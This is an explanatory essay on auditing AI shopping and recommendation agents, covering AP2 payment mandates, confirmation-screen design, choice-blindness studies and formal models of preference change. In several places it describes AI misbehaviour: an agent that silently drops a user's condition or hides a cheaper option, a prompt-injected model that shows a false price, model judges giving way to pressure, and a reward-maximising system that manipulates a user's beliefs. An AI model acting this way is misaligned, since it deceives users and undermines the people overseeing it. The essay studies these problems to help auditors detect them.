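The log should record exactly what the user saw, which choices they had, what they chose and when. An entry that reads "user confirmed" is too vague. If the screen showed "Deluxe room, three nights, €525", the hotel user approved that room at that price, but did not agree to give up "quiet", because nothing on the screen mentioned noise. If the screen had also warned that the room was above a bar, their approval would be much stronger evidence that they accepted the noise.

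### When to ask

An agent should ask before a step that is expensive or hard to undo, such as paying for a non-refundable room. It should also ask after a change to an important condition, such as the rise from €150 to €175. If it waits until checkout to mention the higher price, the user may have spent half an hour looking at rooms above their limit and may accept one to avoid starting again.

The value-of-information rule for clarifying questions has a simpler version for confirmations. The agent should ask if:

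p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent is about to do the wrong thing, q is the chance that the user notices and corrects it, L is the loss from the mistake, and c is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose p is 0.1 and q is 0.5. If the booking is non-refundable and a mistake would waste the full €525, asking saves 0.1 × 0.5 × €525 = €26.25 on average. If the user can cancel for free and a mistake causes only €10 worth of trouble, asking saves €0.50 on average. If c is €1, the agent should ask only in the first case.

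The calculation depends heavily on q, which is easy to overestimate.

### Open and closed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a detailed attempt to build confirmation into purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and in April 2026 contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that will develop it further. Google released version 0.2 at the same time as the contribution, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described that version in late August 2026.

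AP2 records authorisation in mandates, which are signed digital statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides both into closed mandates, which approve one particular purchase, and open mandates, which set limits for a purchase the agent will choose later.

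If the user is present, the process works like this:

1. The agent puts together a purchase, and the merchant signs the details.
2. The agent sends the details to a "trusted surface", a screen that everyone involved relies on to obtain the user's consent.
3. The user reviews the purchase and approves it, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The trusted surface creates the signed, closed mandates. Both contain a code calculated from the merchant's signed details, so nobody can reuse them for a different room or price.

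If the user will be absent, they approve open mandates before leaving. In the documentation's example, a user wants two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy. When it later finds tickets, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can bring the user back to confirm.

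### The screen that obtains consent

Deterministic software, which follows fixed rules, must handle all communication and processing on the trusted surface, rather than a language model. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text from a web page or other source hijacks a model, so it treats every model as a potential attacker. If a model ran the trusted surface, a hijacked agent could show the user a price of €150 and obtain a signature for €175.

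But the shopping agent still writes the contents of the mandate. If it chose a noisy room because it dropped the user's request for a quiet one, the trusted surface will accurately display the noisy room.

An auditor should also check whose signature is on the mandate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, the trusted surface signs with a digital credential that an outside issuer has given the user. In the other, the agent's provider obtains consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. The second is simpler, but it makes the auditor rely on the company whose agent the auditor is examining.

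### Constraints, expiry and receipts

When an agent presents an open mandate, the merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the mandate's constraints. If they don't recognise a constraint, they must treat it as failed. They can then return an error, which may lead the agent to ask the user for direct approval.

The standard constraints suit some hotel conditions better than others.

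| Current condition | How an open mandate could express it |
|---|---|
| €175 a night | A maximum payment of €525 |
| Two beds and breakfast | A list of acceptable rooms |
| Three nights | The same list, if each item covers the right dates |
| Short metro ride acceptable | A list of allowed hotels, if each sells its own rooms |
| Quiet | No standard constraint |

The "execution date" constraint can't cover the three nights, because it limits when the payment happens, not when the user stays. Developers can add constraints, but each one needs a method for evaluating it. "A guest rating of at least 8 out of 10 for quietness" could work if hotels supplied such a rating, but "quiet" alone could not. If the agent listed only rooms it believed to be quiet, the merchant would be checking the agent's list, not the user's condition.

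An open mandate can also go stale. If the user approves €175 and later decides to return to €150, the old mandate still permits the higher price, and the merchant's checks would not reveal the change. AP2 recommends that mandates have the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and that agents let users manage their active mandates. The examples in its documentation expire after an hour. An auditor should compare the time of each purchase with that of the user's latest revision, because a valid mandate can still authorise a stale-goal error.

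After accepting or rejecting a mandate, the merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts. Each receipt gives the result, the time, and a code that identifies the closed mandate. To keep an agent from using one approval to book two hotels, AP2 forbids it to present an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt.

The receipts and mandates together can serve as evidence in a dispute, although AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them. The merchant's copy of an open mandate may also be incomplete, because agents must reveal only the parts the merchant needs for its checks. An auditor should therefore ask the shopping agent's provider for the full version.

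### What a valid mandate leaves out

AP2 explicitly excludes how the agent works out what the user wants. If the hotel agent had used AP2 with the user present, the records could show that the user approved this room for €525, that the hotel agreed to supply it and that the payment went through. Every signature could be valid, but the standard fields would not show that the user had started with a limit of €150, that the agent had suggested raising it, or that "quiet" had disappeared from the searches.

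AP2's *Core Concepts* describes an "intent mandate" from an earlier version of AP2 that included the agent's understanding of the user's prompt in ordinary language. In one sample, this was "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". An auditor could compare such a sentence with the user's own message to see whether the agent had left anything out. The standard mandate fields in version 0.2 don't include this description, though developers can add their own fields.

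Payment companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for companies involved in a payment to look up what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). In the framework American Express published in October 2026, the customer approves the instructions the agent has captured, and those instructions then limit the payment credential the agent can use, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*.

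American Express also plans to protect customers from charges caused by agents' mistakes. However, ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that customers may not be able to claim if their intent was subjective or impossible to verify, such as a request for the "best" or something "really nice". "Quiet" might well raise the same difficulty. The hotel user would then have strong evidence about the price, which they accepted, but weak evidence about the noise, which they never accepted.

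### Whether people notice what they approve

Even a complete and accurate confirmation screen helps only if people notice when something is wrong. Research on choice blindness suggests they often don't. In a typical experiment, someone makes a choice, a researcher secretly swaps it for the alternative, and the person then explains why they chose the option they had rejected.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 people who each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of those choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. They could no longer see the two responses side by side.

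People failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One person picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed them the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and they praised it as specific and accurate.

Some people probably noticed more than they reported, since nine who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. This makes little difference to an auditor, because a user who has doubts but clicks "approve" leaves the same record as one who has none.

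The 91% is not an estimate for hotel bookings, because the participants were judging unfamiliar text in which they had no stake, whereas the hotel user was spending their own money. People may be more alert when they care about the answer. In an earlier experiment that Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their stated moral views. Even if users caught only 9% of mistakes, the confirmation in the earlier calculation would still be worth showing, though it would save 0.1 × 0.09 × €525, or about €4.73, instead of €26.25.

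The result also limits what an auditor can learn by interviewing users. If the hotel user says "I wanted breakfast, so €175 seemed fair", they may be sincerely explaining a choice that the agent made for them.

### Whether model judges do better

Wu gave fifteen language models a similar test. Each model chose the better of two responses and explained its choice. Wu then calmly thanked it for preferring the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected this false account, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

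Some models apparently relied on their written reasons to identify their earlier choices. Four models became significantly more likely to accept the false account when their first answer gave a choice without an explanation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. In this test, the researcher correctly stated the model's choice but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving way was 91.4% across thirteen models. Wu excluded the other two because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false account of their choice.

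The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may be more resistant. The models were also defending their own choices, so the experiment doesn't show how often a judge would believe an agent's false claim about a user's choice. Still, an auditor should have the judge write down its reasons and should avoid leading questions such as "Didn't the user agree to €175?" If the judge changes its verdict after such a question, the new verdict is weak evidence about the session.

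### Approving out of habit

People may also approve a request without considering it at all. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) had 228 people visit eight news websites that each asked for permission to track them. The requests mentioned no benefit from agreeing. Some used designs that favoured agreement, such as a preselected "Agree" option or a refusal option that took extra steps to reach.

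These designs made little difference, because most people agreed to every request anyway. They rated how much they had thought about each decision at an average of 21 on a scale from 0 to 100.

In a second experiment with 255 people, the researchers reversed the designs to favour privacy. Preselecting refusal or making agreement harder to reach led more people to refuse. Many participants' choices therefore seem to have reflected habit and page layout more than a settled view about tracking. People's sense of control did not reveal the problem either, since in the first experiment they felt more in control when refusing took extra steps.

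The participants thought the study was about website design, so the consent requests got in the way of what they had come to do. People probably look more carefully at a €525 payment. But if an agent asks for approval at every step, its users may start to treat a payment screen like a cookie notice. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work at NIST, the US standards agency, has similarly warned of "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

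### A more informative confirmation screen

None of these experiments tested a confirmation screen for a search agent. The following design rules are inferences from them:

- **Show the old and new conditions side by side.** Wu's participants could no longer compare the two responses when they missed the swaps. A user who sees "€150" next to "€175" doesn't have to remember the first figure.
- **Name who proposed each change.** People can mistake a suggestion for their own idea. The label may not change many decisions, since "Sponsored" labels made little difference in the e-book experiments, but it would give the user a chance to correct the record.
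- **Offer a return to the earlier request.** The option should be as easy to choose as approval, and neither should be preselected. It should undo only the change in question, so that a user who restores the €150 limit keeps the second bed.
- **Limit the number of prompts.** The agent can group small changes together and save separate prompts for expensive or irreversible steps.

For the hotel booking, the screen might look like this:

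| Condition | Opening request | This booking | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Quiet | Not checked | You have not changed this |
| Price | At most €150 a night | €175 a night (€75 over your limit in total) | Suggested by the agent |
| Breakfast | Not mentioned | Included | Suggested by the agent |
| Location | Walking distance | A metro ride away | You, after seeing the results |
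| Beds | Not mentioned | Two | You |

Below the table, the user could choose "Book this room", "Look again for €150 or less" or "Change something else". The screen omits the three-night condition because it hasn't changed and the booking meets it. Leaving out such conditions keeps the screen short enough to read.

Software should build the table from the edit log, not from the agent's latest queries. Those queries no longer contained "quiet", so a summary based on them would repeat the omission. The software can't judge whether a room is quiet, so it should mark that condition as unchecked unless it has evidence. It should also put that row near the top, where the user is more likely to see it.

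If the user chose to book after seeing this screen, an auditor would have good evidence that the user knew about the higher price and had an easy way to reject it. The approval would be weaker evidence that the user knew about the noise, because they couldn't learn from "not checked" that the room is above a bar. Someone who approves within a second has probably not read five rows, and someone who has already approved a dozen screens in the session may have stopped reading them.

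### Controls on recommendation feeds

A feed has no checkout, so users rarely have to approve anything. The nearest equivalent is a control such as Meta's CLEAR, described by Guo and colleagues, which records the interests users add or remove.

If a user adds "painting" and the feed shows no more painting than before, the auditor can check whether the system ignored the edit. Removing an interest is also a clear instruction, though users can remove only those that CLEAR displays.

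The auditor shouldn't count an interest as confirmed just because the user left it unchanged. The user may agree with it, or may never have opened the page that lists it. To show that a user had approved the whole list, the platform would have to display it and record a response.

These edits can also become outdated. CLEAR applies them until the user changes them, whereas an AP2 mandate can expire within an hour. That works for lasting tastes, but someone who added "wedding dresses" in March may not want to see them after the wedding in June. The platform could reduce this problem by dating each edit and occasionally asking the user whether old ones still apply.

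## Deciding whether each change was legitimate

A user who approves a €175 room on a clear confirmation screen has accepted the price, but the agent may still have obtained that acceptance unfairly. An auditor therefore has to decide who caused a change and, separately, whether they caused it in an acceptable way. Tracing the change back through the transcript shows only who caused it.

Everyone's choices have causes outside their control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, every account of autonomy is an attempt to explain the difference between influences that undermine it and those that merely play a part in people's decisions.

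Neither the user's own words nor a suggestion from the agent settles whether a change was legitimate, because the user may not have known something the agent hid, and the suggestion may have been good advice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ask whether someone influenced by an AI assistant came to hold false beliefs, made value judgements that weren't really their own, or acted against their values. They similarly don't treat it as harmful in itself when the assistant changes someone's behaviour or when the person defers to it.

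### Four possible standards

An auditor could judge a change by what the user wanted at the start, what they wanted at the end, what they would have wanted without the agent's influence, or what they endorse once they know how the change came about.

The user's initial wishes are easy to find in the log, but they don't account for later needs, such as the sister's bed. They sometimes deserve extra weight, though. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food. A traveller who says "don't let me go above €150, whatever I say later" has similarly asked the agent not to trust their later wishes.

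Final wishes respect changes of mind, but the agent may have produced them. Economists and philosophers have debated this problem for nudges, which influence people's choices without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three kinds of case:

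- The nudge helps people satisfy a clear preference they already had, as when an agent points out which hotels are quiet.
- The nudge helps people with self-control, as Alice wanted.
- People would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge itself produces their later preferences. The test then has no single answer.

Breakfast may belong to the third kind, since the user could be happy with it if someone suggested it and equally happy without it if nobody did. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a harder case, in which a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, and the person may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of "as judged by themselves". An auditor who uses the phrase should at least specify whether it refers to the user's judgement before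 or after the change.

Comparing each change with what the user would have wanted without the agent's influence seems to avoid both problems, but that baseline is hard to estimate for one person. Under it, the agent also gets no credit for useful advice, such as telling the user about a metro line they had never heard of.

Informed endorsement comes closest to testing whether the user accepts the process as well as the result. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes a version of this idea from the philosopher John Christman, who holds that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development when attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted had they attended to it. The lack of resistance must not come from something that inhibits self-reflection. An auditor could approximate this test by telling the user that the agent had found a suitable room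 at €140 and didn't show it to them, then asking whether they still want the €175 room.

The explanation matters because people can't correctly understand their own preferences when the influence on them is hidden. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) takes this argument from Colburn. But disclosure isn't always enough. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works.

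A user's approval is weaker evidence that a change was legitimate if the user doesn't know what happened. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Users in the second group often expressed regret, for example about sending a message that Claude had drafted. Most users in the first group still held the belief and expressed no regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average. These problems were most common in personal matters such as relationships, so the rates don't apply to hotel bookings. But a user who never complained about a hotel booking may not know about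 the €140 room.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when an AI system tries to satisfy someone whose preferences it can change. They start with the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

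Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with several and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in, and R_θ is how they would score the system's actions if they were in state θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects those scores, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. If no policy is best according to every version of the person, someone has to decide which version counts.

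In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The scores below come from another example in the paper with the same mathematical structure.

| Action | Score from original Bob | Score from conspiracy-theorist Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

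Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the system acts three times. If Bob scores each action according to his state when it happens, the totals are:

- Doing nothing: 10 + 10 + 10 = 30
- Showing conspiracy theories: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

A system that maximises this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected at first. If Bob scores all three actions from his final state, the case for influencing him is even stronger, at 300 to 30. If he scores them from his original state, showing him conspiracy theories scores −300, so the system does nothing.

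### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose scores count.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Recommendation for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Influence him | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Influence him | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in old preferences |
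| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the system | Do nothing | Can still favour harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, with no influence on his preferences allowed | Do nothing | May rule out almost all action |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of Bob that the designer selects | Depends on the version | The designer may choose wrongly |
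| ParetoUD | Those of every version of Bob | Do nothing | May rule out almost all action |

ParetoUD is short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. It allows only policies that every version of the person considers at least as good as inaction. Among those, it picks one that can't be changed to suit one version better without suiting another worse.

Scoring against the opening request resembles initial reward, and scoring against the current request resembles final reward, with the same weaknesses. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises a similar pair of choices in alignment methods, which adopt either a fixed target or whatever the system currently infers about the user. Neither choice accounts for how people change.

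Five of the eight notions leave Bob alone if he starts in his original state, but three of these fail in another example. Derek longs to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. Under initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward, the system should encourage him. His wish is real and would persist without the system, so a baseline free of the system's influence doesn't protect him.

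Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD both leave Derek alone, but across five examples the first always favours inaction or its equivalent, and ParetoUD does so in four. In the fifth, ParetoUD recommends making a man more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more water, and Carroll and colleagues aren't sure whether that is acceptable.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight notions of alignment and concludes that all of them either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. A better notion may still exist, since the paper tests only these eight on a few invented examples. But the examples are also easier than real cases, because they assume that the system knows exactly what each version of the person wants, while real systems have to guess.

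The scores in Bob's table actually come from the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has started, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might approve of Diana's trainer. The two cases have identical scores and transitions, so any rule based only on those must treat them alike. An auditor likewise needs evidence of how the agent brought about a change, because comparing the user's satisfaction before and after isn't enough to judge it.

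### Testing Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how a system may change people instead of choosing one version of a person to satisfy. They argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, that they change over time, and that people form them partly through interaction. A system should try to improve someone's well-being within five limits, which they call meta-preferences:

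- **Inner coherence:** The system shouldn't create too much conflict between layers, such as between someone's wants and their values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** The person should still support what happened when they look back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** The person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** The system shouldn't worsen factual errors that shape the person's preferences.
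- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob, because Kanwal and Tran measure it from the person's final preferences, and once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he endorses what the system did.

Bounded influence might protect him. It requires:

Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ_max for every t

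Here Δₜ is the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. B limits the sum of these distances over time, and δ_max limits each one. Suppose the baseline is inaction and the distance between the two versions of Bob is 1. Bob is at a distance of 1 after each of the three actions, for a total of 3. If δ_max is at least 1, a budget of 3 permits all three actions, while a budget below 1 forbids converting him at all. Kanwal and Tran leave the budget, the distance measure and the baseline open. If Diana has the same baseline and distance, any budget that prevents Bob's conversion also prevents her trainer from helping her.

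Epistemic integrity works better because the framework records beliefs separately from preferences. Conspiracy theories would presumably make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana, so auditors can use this limit to distinguish the two cases, which they could not do from the scores alone. But the limit covers only factual errors, so a hotel agent could still talk someone into a €175 room with praise that contains nothing false. Carroll and colleagues also warn that beliefs and preferences are difficult to separate in practice.

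Constructive Alignment therefore still faces the trade-off that Carroll and colleagues found. Strict limits lead back to excessive caution, and loose ones permit the influence they were supposed to prevent. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, but they acknowledge that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements. Their proposal is more useful to an auditor as a source of specific checks, such as whether the agent left the user falsely believing that no cheaper room existed.

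### A verdict table for auditors

The following table combines these standards with the earlier evidence on steering and confirmation. It is not a published or tested method. Disclosure covers the change and any interest the agent had in it, such as a commission. Later endorsement means whether the user approves of the change after learning how it came about.

| Origin | Disclosure | Options offered | Confirmation | Later endorsement | Verdict |
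|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted revision | Not needed | Not needed | The user's own request | Not needed | Accept |
| Result-prompted revision | The agent presented the results accurately | It left out no suitable option that met the old condition | The user's own request | Not needed | Accept |
| Agent-proposed change | The agent explained the change and any commission | It offered a suitable option under the old condition, or truthfully said there was none | The user approved the specific change | Helpful but not needed | Accept |
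| Result-prompted or agent-proposed | The agent misled the user or hid a commission | Or it hid a suitable option | Any | None, or the user objects | Reject |
| Result-prompted or agent-proposed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, or a general "yes" | None | Undetermined |
| Silent change | None | None | None | Not applicable | Not a revision; drift if it departs from the current request |

If the auditor accepts a change, it becomes part of the reference point. If the auditor rejects it, the old condition still applies.

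A user's confirmation alone isn't enough for the auditor to accept a change they would otherwise reject, because the user may not have known about a better option. It can be enough if the user knows about that option and still endorses the change. For example, if the user learns about the €140 room and still prefers the one at €175, the auditor has little reason to insist on the old limit. The report should still mention that the agent hid the cheaper room, since the next user might have wanted it.

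Auditors need to be able to mark a change "undetermined" because logs are often incomplete. Accepting every unclear change would let an agent improve its score by keeping poor records, but rejecting them all would blame some agents for giving good advice. Auditors can leave undetermined changes out of the reference point for scoring, but should list them separately so that readers don't mistake them for proven faults.

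### The hotel booking scores 3/5

For the hotel session, we assume that the agent didn't hide any suitable hotels within walking distance, and that the log doesn't show whether the agent had found a cheaper two-bed room or would earn a commission.

| Change | Origin | Disclosure | Options offered | Confirmation | Later endorsement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two beds | Unprompted revision | Not needed | Not needed | The user's own request | Not needed | Accept |
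| Short metro ride | Result-prompted revision | The listings gave the locations | No suitable closer hotel left out | The user's own words | Not needed | Accept |
| Breakfast and €175 | Agent-proposed change | Price stated, commission unknown | Unknown | "Yes" to the recommendation | Not asked | Undetermined |
| "Quiet" dropped | Silent change | None | None | None | Not applicable | Drift |

More evidence about cheaper rooms and any commission could show whether the third change was legitimate. Breakfast may need to be judged separately from the price, since the user could have wanted it without wanting to pay more. Accepting breakfast but not the price would give a score of 4/6.

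The missing "quiet" is a fault whatever the auditor decides about the price.

With only the beds and the metro ride accepted, the reference point has five conditions, and the booking meets three.

| Condition | Opening request | Current request | Accepted changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nights | Met | Met | Met |
| Quiet | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Price | Not met (€150 limit) | Met (€175) | Not met (€150 limit) |
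| Location | Not met (walking distance) | Met (short metro ride) | Met (short metro ride) |
| Two beds | Not included | Met | Met |
| Breakfast | Not included | Met | Not included |
| **Score** | **1/4** | **5/6** | **3/5** |

An auditor should report all three scores because each measures something different. The 1/4 compares the booking with what the user wanted before the agent could influence them in this session. The 5/6 measures how well the agent followed everything the user had agreed to by the end. The 3/5 leaves out the changes the auditor couldn't accept.

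The 3/5 score depends most on the auditor's judgement, even though it may look like a fair compromise. It would have been 5/6 if the auditor had accepted breakfast and the €175 price. Publishing the other scores lets readers see how much that decision matters. It also makes the result harder to game, because an agent that ignores revisions will score badly on the current request, and one that talks users into paying more will score badly on the opening request.

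The scores have different denominators, so the report should include the conditions behind them. The booking fails on noise under all three reference points, on price under two, and on location under one. Noise is therefore the strongest finding against the agent, while the finding on price depends on whether the agent had a cheaper room to offer.
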